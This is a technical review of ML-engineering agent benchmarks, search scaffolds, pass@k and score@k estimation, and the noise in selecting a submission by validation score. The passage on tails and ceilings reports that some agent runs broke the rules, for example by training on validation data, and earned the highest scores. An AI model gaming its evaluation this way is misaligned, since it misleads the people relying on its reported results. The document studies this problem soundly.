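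Results were similar on a second benchmark, NatureBench, where agents try to beat the published results of recent papers in Nature-family journals. Across 40 tasks of eight hours each, Malena succeeded in 21.7% of runs with GLM 5.2, compared with 17.5% for AiScientist and 10.8% for MLEvolve. With Kimi K3, Malena and AiScientist both succeeded in about 27%. These are oracle results, and agents could request their test score as often as they liked. MLEvolve did so about half as often as the others, so it had fewer chances to succeed.

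A simple scaffold can also be expensive to run. Malena sends its whole conversation so far back to the model at every turn. With GLM 5.2, estimated model costs were $12.12 per run for Malena and $1.95 for AiScientist. Renting the processor for 24 hours costs between $24 and $85, so hardware is still the larger expense. But someone with cheap hardware might reasonably prefer AiScientist.

### Eight processors with a shared population

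The strongest evidence in favour of search structure comes from AIRA2, which Hambardzumyan and colleagues, mostly at Meta, designed for long runs on several processors. A central program stores every finished solution and its score. Eight agents, each with its own Nvidia H200 processor, work at the same time. Whenever one becomes free, AIRA2 proceeds as follows:

1. It picks a parent from the stored solutions, or two parents in 15% of cases.
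2. The free agent receives the parent's code and works on it interactively, running tests and fixing errors until it submits a new solution.
3. A separate program scores the solution and adds it to the store, where any agent can receive it as a parent.

The search chooses a parent at random, with odds that depend on rank. Among N solutions, the one ranked r gets a weight of (N − r + 1)⁵, and its chance of selection is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. With the six programs in the leaf example, A3 would have a 64% chance, compared with 37% under the evolutionary rule described earlier. With 100 programs, the best one has a chance of only about 6%, so the search spreads across more parents as the store grows.

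The tests covered 30 competitions, almost the same ones used to test Malena, with three runs each. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, AIRA2 reached an average percentile of 81.5 after 24 hours and 83.1 after 72. The best rival on the leaderboard by this measure, CobraAgent, reached 72.7. But CobraAgent won more medals in 24 hours, 78.9% against 72.2%, and it used one processor instead of eight. After three hours, when AIRA2 had used the same 24 processor-hours as CobraAgent's full run, its percentile was 71.7. The extra hardware therefore accounts for much of AIRA2's lead in percentile, though AIRA2 is also at a disadvantage because it trains on only 80% of the labelled data.

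The comparisons within AIRA2 are more informative because they all use the same backbone model, Gemini 3.0 Pro. In the independent (best-of-K) version, the agents started every solution from scratch.

| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 processors, shared population | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 4 processors, shared population | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 processors, independent attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
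| 1 processor, evolutionary search | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Independent attempts improved quickly and then levelled off, gaining 1.2 percentile points between 24 and 72 hours. The shared population gained 4.2 points over the same period and finished 10.8 points ahead. By the end, one processor that could build on its earlier solutions had almost caught up with eight processors working without that ability.

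Sharing also made better use of the hardware. After 24 processor-hours in total, eight processors with a shared population were 3.1 points ahead of one processor, and after 144 they were 7.5 points ahead. But eight processors did no better than four after the first few hours.

The averages have standard errors of about 3.5 points. Much of that error probably comes from differences in difficulty between competitions, which pairing by task would remove. The independent version lacked parents, crossover and selection, so it is also unclear which of the three helped. Replacing Gemini 3.0 Pro with 3.1 Pro added 9.7 points at 24 hours, more than the 7.8 points added by the shared population.

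### Common and rare improvements in FML-bench

Zou and colleagues compared search strategies on research code instead of Kaggle competitions. Each of the 18 tasks in FML-bench starts from a working method in a public codebase, and the agent has to improve it. The tasks include making a classifier fairer, protecting the privacy of its training data and making a language model forget particular facts. Testing a program once takes at most 40 minutes. Each agent made three runs per task, with 100 tests in each, which took about 30 hours.

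The score is the improvement over the starting method divided by the distance between the worst and best possible results, or zero if there is no improvement. In one task, which is to classify misleadingly coloured digits, the starting method gets 28.7% right, so a score of 0.245 means an accuracy of about 53%.

| Agent | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | tree search in four stages, with a journal of past experiments | 0.193 |
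| Autoresearch | greedy; keeps a change only if the validation score rises | 0.192 |
| AIDE | greedy tree search with repairs | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | evolutionary search with separate populations | 0.151 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search with UCT | 0.132 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | separate ideas, each developed on its own | 0.132 |

The top agents nearly tied overall, but results differed widely between tasks. Autoresearch came first or last on ten of the 18. To find out why, Zou and colleagues calculated how much improvement the agents had found on each task relative to how far they had changed the code, then split the tasks in half by that ratio. Autoresearch did best on the nine tasks where improvements were common, averaging 0.349. On the nine where they were rare, it averaged 0.035, about half of The AI Scientist v2's 0.067.

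This pattern is plausible, since greedy search can get stuck at a local optimum. But the researchers split the tasks afterwards, using the agents' results. A task can also end up in the "rare" half because there is little room for improvement. On one task in that half, the starting method already has an accuracy of 86.3%, so no agent could score above 0.137. Another starts at 7.9%, so this limit doesn't apply to the whole group.

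The seventh agent tests the idea more directly by switching from greedy search to as many as three branches after about 50 tests with almost no progress. It averaged 0.208 and came first or second in both halves. But its settings were based on measurements from the earlier 324 runs on the same tasks, so its lead may not carry over to new tasks.

### Whether the findings conflict

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect the value of a search.

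| | Malena tests | AIRA2 tests | FML-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of the search | coding session of up to 6 hours, or one 24-hour session | interactive session that ends in one solution | one edit and one test |
| What later steps receive | parent's code and design notes, or the whole session | code and scores from a shared store | from the current best program to a full journal |
| Processors | 1 | 1 to 8 | 1 |
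| Length | 24 hours | 72 hours | 100 tests |

The results differ most clearly for independent attempts, which finished 2.7 percentile points behind the best tree search in the Malena tests but 7.8 points behind the shared population after 24 hours of AIRA2. The amount of computing could explain most of this difference. AIRA2's eight processors used 192 processor-hours in a day, while each Malena test used 24. AIRA2 reached 24 processor-hours after three hours, when the shared population led by 5.2 points. That lead is within the interval of −1.44 to +6.60 that Brilliantov and colleagues found for tree search, and close to Malena's own lead of 5.1 points over independent sessions.

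AIRA2's independent attempts levelled off after about nine hours, or 72 processor-hours, a point no Malena test reached. This is consistent with the Malena tests, where best-of-N also started strongly and slowed down later. Both studies therefore support letting later work build on earlier work, especially in long runs, but neither shows that this requires a search tree.

The FML-bench results partly support this. The AI Scientist v1, which could not use what it learned from one idea to improve another, tied for last place. Autoresearch passed on little more than its current best program and did as well as an agent with a tree and a journal. But AIRA kept a tree and also came last, so keeping earlier results is not enough to do well. AIRA's search rule, UCT, is closely related to the rule with the highest average among the four strategies in the Malena tests. The small number of steps in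 those tests or AIRA's use of average scores could explain the difference, but no experiment has separated these two explanations.

Interactive coding sessions made the largest difference in the Malena tests, but replacing them with single replies in AIRA2 lowered performance by only 5.5 percentile points at three hours and 2.3 at 72 hours. The sessions may matter less in AIRA2 because it passes error messages and program output on to the next attempt, so a model that can't correct a mistake immediately can correct it later. The benefits of search structure and interactive sessions seem to overlap, which would explain why a tree adds little once the model can test its own code.

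The effect of communication between agents is harder to explain. Sharing helped in AIRA2, but performance fell when Brilliantov and colleagues let Malena sessions send each other messages. They ran three sessions side by side on one processor, on 14 competitions of moderate difficulty. Without contact, the sessions reached a percentile of 67.8, about the same as one session alone (66.5). With messages, the percentile fell to 58.9, and the medal rate was 33.3%, compared with 55.7% for a single session.

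Competition for the processor can't be the main reason, because the silent sessions shared it too. Interruptions may be part of the reason, because four automatic reminders of the time lowered a single session's result by 5.5 points in a separate test. AIRA2's agents get other agents' work only at the start of a task, so it doesn't interrupt them. Selection probably matters too. The best program from the messaging sessions was nearly as good as the best from a single session, but the agents often submitted a different one. AIRA2 scores every solution on the same data, which makes that mistake less likely.

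None of the three studies gave several Malena sessions a processor each and let them exchange finished programs. None of them gave one long session eight processors for 72 hours either, so it is unknown whether AIRA2's population would beat a model that managed the same hardware by itself.

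## Calculating what k attempts are worth

Suppose a researcher runs an agent 16 times on one competition, and it wins a medal in four of those runs. A single attempt has a 25% chance of a medal. The same 16 runs are enough to estimate the chance of winning at least one medal in two attempts, or in eight.

### Estimating pass@k from recorded runs

Imagine drawing k of the 16 runs at random. The draw contains no medal only if all k runs come from the 12 that failed. With n runs and c successes, the share of draws with at least one success is:

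pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. For k = 2 there are 120 possible pairs, and 66 of them contain no medal, so pass@2 is 45%.

| k | Possible draws | Draws with no medal | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 12 | 25% |
| 2 | 120 | 66 | 45% |
| 4 | 1,820 | 495 | 73% |
| 8 | 12,870 | 495 | 96% |

For a whole benchmark, the researcher applies the formula to each competition separately and averages the results.

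The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is right on average. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that every run in a given set of k fails is (1 − p)^k. The fraction of all such sets that fail completely therefore has the same expected value.

A more obvious method is to make one batch of k attempts and record whether any succeeded, but this gives only a yes or a no for each competition. If each run has a 10% chance of a medal, the true pass@8 is 57%, and the result of a single batch of eight has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. Averaging two separate batches of eight reduces this to 35 points, and applying the formula to the same 16 runs reduces it to 31.

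Another shortcut is to insert the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k. With four medals in 16 runs and k = 8, this gives 90%, while the formula gives 96%. The shortcut's estimates are too low on average. Its figure of 90% would be correct if the true chance of a medal were 25%, but the researcher knows only the observed rate. With a true chance of 25%, some sets of 16 runs will contain two medals and others six. Over all such sets, the formula's estimates average 90% and the shortcut's average about 84%. Chen and colleagues found that the shortcut still underestimates when n is more than five times k. Its error shrinks as n grows, so an agent can appear to improve merely because someone tested it more often.

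The formula becomes unreliable when k is close to n. At k = n there is only one possible draw, so the estimate for a competition is either 0% or 100%. An agent with one medal in 16 runs has an estimated pass@8 of 50% and a pass@16 of 100%, but without that medal both would be 0%. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) lists two assumptions behind the formula, that n is reasonably large relative to k and that the runs are independent.

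### What eight attempts did for o1-preview

The medal rates for o1-preview on MLE-bench, 16.9% with one attempt and 34.1% with eight, come from this formula. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each competition and GPT-4o 36 times, and applied the formula only to values of k up to half the number of runs.

Eight attempts would have helped far more if every competition had been equally hard. With a 16.9% chance of a medal in each, pass@8 would be 1 − 0.831⁸, or about 77%. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives 42% at k = 6, also well above the 17.0% it achieved. The medals must therefore be concentrated in some competitions, where extra attempts often repeat an earlier success.

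The two figures for o1-preview are consistent with the agent having an even chance of a medal in about 26 competitions and no chance in the other 49. Its actual chances don't divide so neatly, but the breakdown by competition type also suggests that its successes are concentrated. The agent won medals in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity competitions and 8.8% at medium-complexity ones. It succeeded in 60% of attempts at predicting a number from an image, but never in eight other categories, including object detection and image segmentation.

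These results don't determine what would happen with more attempts. If the agent had no chance of a medal in 49 competitions, the medal rate would stay at 34% however large k became. But its chances could instead vary smoothly across competitions, with most of them close to zero. A Beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) with parameters 0.12 and 0.59 also gives 16.9% and 34.1%, and it predicts 39% at k = 16 and 51% at k = 100. Sixteen runs per competition can hardly separate the two possibilities, since an agent with a 17% chance of a medal will still win none in 16 runs about one time in twenty.

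### How success grows with k

On a single task, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average over many tasks usually improves much more slowly. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined this with Pythia, a family of small language models, on 128 mathematics problems. Each problem followed the exponential rule, but the average followed a power law:

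−log(pass@k) ≈ a × k^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the problems. When pass@k is high, the left side is close to the share of tasks still unsolved.

The hardest tasks cause the slow growth. If every attempt has a 50% chance of success, nine attempts leave only 0.2% of tasks unsolved. If the chances are instead spread evenly across tasks between 0 and 1, a single attempt still succeeds half the time, but the share left unsolved after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine. Nearly all of those remaining failures come from tasks with a very small p.

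Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the power law holds for large k when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b − 1), and, under mild conditions, only then. When very few tasks have p near 0, the failure rate falls faster than any power law, as *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) also shows. The Beta distribution fitted to o1-preview has b = 0.12, so at large k, doubling the attempts removes only about 8% of the remaining failures.

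This suggests that researchers can forecast pass@k better by fitting a distribution to the tasks' single-attempt success rates and calculating pass@k from it than by extending the curve by eye. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, this method's error in estimating b was about a tenth of the error from fitting a line to the curve. The method still depends on choosing a suitable family of distributions.

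Software repair tasks vary in difficulty for agents in the same way. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran several agents ten times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a reported fault in a real codebase. They also calculated how often five attempts would all succeed.

| Model | One attempt | At least one of five | All five | At least one of five, if all tasks were equally hard |
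|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 88% |
| Devstral-2 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 99% |

The choice of k can also reverse a ranking. In one setting of *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, agents made eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. A Gemini model succeeded at least once on 19 tasks and Claude Opus on 17, so Gemini had the higher pass@8 (76% against 68%). But Opus succeeded on all eight attempts at six tasks, and Gemini did so on none. Someone who needs two attempts in a row to work would choose Opus, which had a 33% chance of achieving this against Gemini's 24%.

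### Estimating score@k

Pass@k treats a submission that just misses a medal like one that fails completely. Score@k, the expected best score among k attempts, keeps the difference. To estimate it from n recorded runs, the researcher sorts their scores from the lowest, x₁, to the highest, xₙ. The i-th score is the best of a draw if the other k − 1 runs all come from the i − 1 below it, so its weight is the share of draws for which this is true:

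score@k = Σ [ C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k) ] × xᵢ, summed from i = k to n

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that this estimate is unbiased. If every score is 0 or 1, the estimate is the same as the pass@k formula's.

The four attempts at the leaf task had hidden test accuracies of 85%, 87%, 89% and 91%. For k = 2 their weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

| k | score@k |
|---|---|
| 1 | 88.0% |
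| 2 | 89.7% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 91.0% |

For a metric where lower is better, the researcher first reverses the sign of each score. Failed runs also need a score, perhaps that of a trivial submission, because leaving them out would make a single attempt look better than it is. About one in six of o1-preview's runs on MLE-bench ended without a valid submission.

### The expected best of k normal draws

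If a single attempt has a probability F(x) of scoring x or less, the best of k independent attempts has a probability of F(x)^k of doing so. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) uses this to show that the best of several results has a higher expected value than a typical one whenever results vary at all. How much higher depends on the shape of the distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

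score@k = μ + σ × e(k)

Here e(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 0.56 for k = 2, 1.03 for k = 4, 1.42 for k = 8 and 1.77 for k = 16. The second attempt adds 0.56 standard deviations, while the ninth through sixteenth together add only 0.34.

Because the gain is proportional to σ, best-of-k favours agents whose scores vary more. Suppose agent X averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 5, and agent Y averages 45 with a standard deviation of 10. With four attempts each, their expected best scores are about level at 55, and with 16 attempts Y leads by 62.7 to 58.8. Developers can exploit this by making an agent more random. For one model that Chen and colleagues tested, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. An agent tuned for a best-of-16 result may therefore be a poor choice for a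 job that allows only one attempt.

The normal formula predicted the gains fairly well in one experiment. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicted flight delays and let them improve it. The score was AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. They tested three agents with two models each, running each pairing 52 times. Then they calculated the result of making k attempts and submitting the one with the best validation score, excluding any that broke the rules.

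| Attempts | Median AUC | Gain over one attempt (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7412 | – |
| 3 | 0.7493 | 0.0081 (0.0063 to 0.0098) |
| 5 | 0.7526 | 0.0114 (0.0085 to 0.0131) |
| 10 | 0.7548 | 0.0136 (0.0113 to 0.0154) |

Ten attempts raised the median by 1.2 to 1.6 between-run standard deviations, depending on the pairing. If scores were normally distributed, the increase would be 1.5 standard deviations. The extra attempts mainly protected against a bad run, raising the 5th percentile of the submitted results by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076.

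Gains on MLE-bench also look modest on a continuous scale. In *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) scored agents on 51 of its competitions, with 0 for the worst human entry and 100 for the best. AIDE with GPT-4o averaged 49.6 over three one-hour runs, and taking the best of the three raised the average to 50.7. The largest such gain among the systems they tested was 4.7 points. These averages leave out failed runs, so they understate the value of trying again. Even so, they help explain how a medal rate can double without submissions getting much better, because a small improvement can be enough to cross the medal threshold.

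### Tails, ceilings and shared causes

Scores may not follow a normal distribution. The exponential distribution has a heavier upper tail, so exceptionally high scores are more common, while the uniform distribution has a maximum score. The table gives the expected best score from k attempts for all three distributions, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Distribution | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
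|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (hard ceiling) | 0.58 | 1.04 | 1.35 | 1.53 |
| Normal | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.42 | 1.77 |
| Exponential (heavier tail) | 0.50 | 1.08 | 1.72 | 2.38 |

The three curves are almost the same up to k = 4. By k = 16 they differ by up to 0.85 standard deviations, so a researcher can't safely extend a curve from four attempts to 16 without knowing the shape of the tail.

A heavy tail is plausible where one rare idea, such as a much faster algorithm, solves the problem. It can also be a sign of cheating. In the flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for example by training on the validation data, and these included the seven highest scores. Excluding all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. A larger k makes it more likely that the best result comes from a run that broke the rules.

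Scores on machine learning tasks often have a ceiling. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and noise in the data often keeps the highest achievable score below that. An agent that already beats 98% of human entries can gain at most two percentile points, no matter how many attempts it gets.

Correlation between attempts reduces the gain further. If the scores are normal and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the correlation multiplies the expected gain by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the best of 16 attempts is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.77, about what six independent attempts would give. Attempts can be correlated because they share notes, starting code or a faulty copy of the data.

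A related error is to use the wrong standard deviation. The σ in the formula is the standard deviation of scores across repeated runs of one agent on one task. Pooling scores from easy and hard tasks gives a larger figure, which overstates the gain from extra attempts because running an agent again doesn't change the task's difficulty.

### Sixteen agents against four people

Suppose people's scores on a task are normally distributed, and agents' scores have the same spread but average 1.5 standard deviations lower. The average agent then does worse than about 93% of people. Scores in this section are in standard deviations, with the human average set to 0.

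| Result | Expected score |
|---|---|
| One agent attempt | −1.50 |
| Best of 16 agent attempts | −1.50 + 1.77 = +0.27 |
| One person | 0 |
| Best of 4 people | +1.03 |

The best of 16 agents beats a randomly chosen person 59% of the time but beats the best of four people only 19% of the time. A report could therefore truthfully say that either group performs better, depending on whether it compares the agents with one person or with the best of four.

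The agents need 10 attempts to match the average person, 32 to match the best of two people, and just over 100 to match the best of four. Each time the human group doubles, the agents need more than three times as many attempts. That may still be worthwhile if agents are cheap enough. These figures assume that someone can identify the best attempt, and any mistake in choosing it lowers the agents' result.

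This result depends heavily on the assumption of equal spread. If agents varied half as much as people, the best of 16 would score −0.62, below even the average person. If they varied twice as much, it would score +2.03, well above the best of four people. So an evaluator who knows only the two averages can't work out who wins at a given k.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Repeated runs of an agent can give very different results. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office software, one agent's scores on a single task ranged from 0 to 0.679 over three runs from the same starting state. Averaging over many tasks reduces this variation, but Bjarnason and colleagues still found that an agent's average score over 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points between runs, and that its best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

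Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this variation. Small differences in how computers round and batch calculations can change a single word, which can change everything after it. In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and failed the task, while the other continued with "Let me check" and solved it.

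A common approximation gives the number of runs each agent needs:

runs per agent ≈ 16 × σ² / d²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to detect. With this many runs, a standard test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, where the median σ is 1.5 points, detecting a difference of two points takes nine runs per agent, and detecting a difference of one point takes 36.

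MLE-bench has only 75 competitions, so chance has a larger effect. If o1-preview had an even chance of a medal in 26 of them and no chance in the rest, its medal rate would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points from run to run. Detecting a difference of five points between two agents would then take eight runs of each, and detecting a difference of two points would take 46. With three runs of each, the minimum in the benchmark's guidelines, the smallest detectable difference would be almost eight points.

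Ranking agents on a single task takes even more runs. In the flight-delay experiment, the average scores of the six pairings differed by at most 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation of 0.0107 between runs of the same pairing. Three attempts were enough to get a noticeably better program, but far too few to show which agent was better. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two pairings that shared a model, using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of possible draws. They estimated that telling two agents apart on one model would take about 39 to 113 runs of each.

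An estimate of pass@k needs its own confidence interval. With four medals in 16 runs, the 95% interval for the true single-attempt chance is about 7% to 52%. This gives a range for pass@8 of 45% to more than 99%, so the 96% calculated earlier is an imprecise estimate for that one competition. Averaging over 75 competitions narrows the interval considerably.

The researcher can calculate an interval for score@k with the bootstrap, which Brilliantov and colleagues used to compare scaffolds. In each round, the researcher redraws the runs at random, with replacement, and recalculates score@k. With several tasks, the researcher redraws the runs separately within each task, and also redraws the tasks if the claim is meant to cover new ones. The intervals in the flight-delay table came from 2,000 such rounds. Even with 312 runs, the gain from three attempts was uncertain by about a fifth in either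 direction.

The bootstrap works badly when k is close to n, because no redrawn set can contain a score higher than the best one observed. For the four leaf attempts, the upper end of the interval for score@4 cannot exceed 91%, even though a fifth attempt might well score higher.

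## Choosing which result to submit

Extra attempts improve the submitted result as much as they improve pass@k and score@k only if someone can identify the best attempt. An agent has to choose by validation score, and the top-scoring candidate is usually both good and lucky, but the luck doesn't carry over to the hidden test data.

### Why the winner looks better than it is

Suppose an agent has written 16 candidate programs. A program's true quality is the score it would get on an unlimited supply of new data. Across the programs, true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each validation score is the true quality plus a random error, which also has a standard deviation of 1, so validation scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest validation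 score will average about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5.

The candidate with the highest validation score has a true quality of only about 1.25. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of validation scores, so on average half of a candidate's lead is due to error. The winner's score is therefore about 1.25 too high. The best of the 16 candidates has a true quality of 1.77, but the agent often picks a different one, which lowers the quality of its submission by about 0.52 on average.

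In general, let σ be the standard deviation of quality, s the standard deviation of the error, and r = σ² / (σ² + s²) the share of the variance that comes from quality. With e(k) again standing for the expected maximum of k standard normal draws:

- the highest validation score is e(k) × √(σ² + s²);
- the true quality of that candidate is e(k) × σ × √r;
- the true quality of the best candidate is e(k) × σ.

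| Error (s), with σ = 1 and k = 16 | Highest validation score | True quality of that candidate | True quality of the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 3.95 | 0.79 | 1.77 |

As the error grows, the winner looks better and is actually worse.

The error in a validation score depends mainly on the number of validation rows. For a program with 90% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points with 500 rows and 0.4 with 5,000. If all the candidates use the same rows, they share part of this error, because difficult rows lower every candidate's score, and the shared part doesn't affect the ranking. If each candidate uses its own randomly chosen rows, the errors are independent, and all of the error can change the ranking.

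A longer search still helps when validation scores contain only random error of this kind. Going from 16 candidates to 100 raises the highest validation score to 3.5 and the winner's true quality from 1.25 to 1.77. Faulty evaluations, however, can make a longer search harmful. Suppose each candidate has a 1% chance of containing a bug that gives an average program a perfect validation score. Among 16 candidates, the chance of at least one such bug is 15%, and the winner's expected quality falls from 1.25 to 1.06. Among 100 candidates, the chance is 63% and the expected quality falls from 1.77 to 0.65, so the longer search produces a worse submission on average.

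Oracle selection also benefits from luck, because hidden test scores contain errors too. If the test data in the first example are as noisy as the validation data, the highest test score among the 16 candidates is also about 2.5, but the program that earned it has a true quality of about 1.25. The self-selected program is just as good on average, but its expected test score is 1.25, so the measured selection gap is about 1.25. A measured selection gap is therefore an upper limit on what a better method of choosing could gain.

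### What the final choice costs in medals

To measure how much relying on validation scores reduces performance, Toledo and colleagues compared three arrangements on MLE-bench Lite, with DeepSeek-R1 as the underlying model. In the normal arrangement, validation scores guided the search and determined the submission. In the second, validation scores still guided the search, but the researchers picked the final program by its hidden test score. In the third, test scores guided the search and determined the submission.

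Using the test score only to pick the final program raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the agent. Rewriting the operators had raised it by 5.7 points, and replacing greedy search with tree search had raised it by about 1.5. The choice of submission therefore had more effect than either change, although some of that gain must be due to luck with the test rows.

Using test scores instead of validation scores throughout raised the medal rate by 9.4 points for Monte Carlo tree search, 12.4 for evolutionary search, 15 for greedy search with the new operators and 16.6 for AIDE. For tree search and evolutionary search, the final choice accounted for the whole gain. Their searches found equally good programs with either kind of score, but the agents often submitted the wrong one when they relied on validation scores. For the two greedy agents, the final choice accounted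 for more than 60% of the gain. The rest presumably came from the search, since a greedy agent guided by a misleading score keeps building on the wrong program.

Toledo and colleagues also took the three programs with the best validation scores and reported the best test score among them. This added about 10 points to the medal rate, nearly as much as picking the best test score from all the programs. In the example with 16 candidates, the best of the top three has a true quality of about 1.6, compared with 1.25 for the top candidate alone.

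This is still oracle selection, because picking the best of the three requires knowing their test scores. A contestant could gain the 10 points only in a competition that accepted three final submissions and counted the best. But the result shows that the best programs are usually near the top of the validation ranking, so it may be enough to examine a few top-ranked programs more carefully.

### Hidden evaluation in AIRA2

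Hambardzumyan and colleagues tried to make the scores more reliable in AIRA2, the system with eight processors and a shared population. They call their method Hidden Consistent Evaluation:

1. The researchers split the labelled rows once, at random, into training (80%), search (10%) and selection (10%) rows, and every run uses the same split.
2. When an agent hands in a solution, a separate program runs it in a clean copy of the agent's environment and scores it on the search and selection rows.
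3. The agents and the search see only the score on the search rows.
4. When the time is up, AIRA2 submits the solution with the best score on the selection rows. It doesn't retrain the solution on the rows it held back.

For comparison, the researchers ran a version in which agents chose their own validation rows and reported their own scores, as in AIDE. The table gives average percentiles with Gemini 3.0 Pro.

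| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden and consistent | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score themselves | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a gain of 13.0 percentile points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72. The differences between the averages in the table are slightly larger, at 15.0 and 19.7 points.

The version with hidden evaluation already led by 16.5 points after three hours, so preventing a decline late in the run can't explain most of its lead. The lead may come mainly from avoiding poor submissions. At 24 hours, the two versions won gold medals at nearly the same rate, 32.2% with hidden evaluation and 30.7% without, but the rate for any medal was 57.8% with it and 46.5% without.

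### Noise or memorisation

Earlier researchers saw test results level off or fall while validation scores kept rising, and attributed this to overfitting, in which the agents gradually fit their programs to the particular validation rows. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the cause was noisy evaluation instead. An agent that changes its validation rows from one program to the next will sometimes get an easy set, and a bug can produce a high score at any time. A longer search produces more of these false successes.

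They first reproduced the problem. When agents scored themselves, performance peaked early and then declined. The decline disappeared with hidden evaluation. They then looked for signs that the agents had overfitted to the search rows. If the agents had overfitted, the solution with the best search score should have done worse and worse on the test data as the run continued. Instead, its test performance kept improving, and it did almost as well as the solution chosen on the unseen selection rows.

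The third step is good evidence that receiving scores as feedback for 72 hours did little harm. It is weaker evidence about the earlier systems, whose agents had the answers to their validation rows and could have trained on them. Hidden evaluation removed both that possibility and the noise, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also expect that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing time.

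Since the separate selection rows made so little difference, most of the gain must come from the fixed split, the hidden answers or the external scoring. In the example with 16 candidates, the winner's true quality is 1.25 whether it is chosen using the first set of rows or a second, equally noisy set. Ranking the candidates by the average of both scores raises it to 1.44. Fresh data are therefore most useful when combined with the search scores, unless the search has overfitted to the search rows.

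Even with hidden evaluation, the submitted solution was about 4 percentile points below the oracle's choice at 24 hours and slightly closer at 72.

### Independent attempts are harder to compare

Brilliantov and colleagues measured the selection gap for each way of arranging coding sessions within 24 hours, including Malena's single session. The figures are average percentiles on 29 competitions with GLM 5.2.

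| Arrangement | Self-selected | Oracle-selected | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |
| Chain | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| Greedy | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| UCB1 | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Best-of-N | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |

Malena's submissions beat those from independent sessions by 5.1 points, but the oracle results are almost identical. The independent sessions produced programs about as good as Malena's, but the ones selected for submission were worse.

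One possible reason, which Brilliantov and colleagues suspect, is that each independent session designs its own validation split, so 92% in one session may be a worse result than 90% in another. If so, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods among the candidates and not with the number of submissions, but they didn't test this. Another possible reason is that independent sessions produce programs that differ more in quality, so the oracle's choice among them improves the result more, even when the validation scores are comparable.

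Running more sessions widened the gap between the oracle result and the submitted result. When three Malena sessions ran in parallel without exchanging messages, the oracle result rose from 69.3 to 71.8, but the submitted result barely changed and the medal rate fell slightly. The gap grew more in a 12-hour version with automatic time reminders, where three sessions raised the oracle result from 63.2 to 70.4 but the submitted result only from 58.8 to 59.8. In that version, reporting only oracle results would overstate the improvement a user gets by about six points.

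The researchers also tested three remedies on independent sessions with a 12-hour budget:

| Remedy | Self-selected | Oracle-selected | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict rules for validation in the prompt | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| A shared starting program with a validation split | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| A fixed split with hidden answers | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

None of them clearly improved the submitted result. The shared starting program reduced the selection gap the most, but mainly because the best programs were worse. A small gap therefore does not by itself show that an agent is good; an agent with only one candidate, for example, has a gap of zero.

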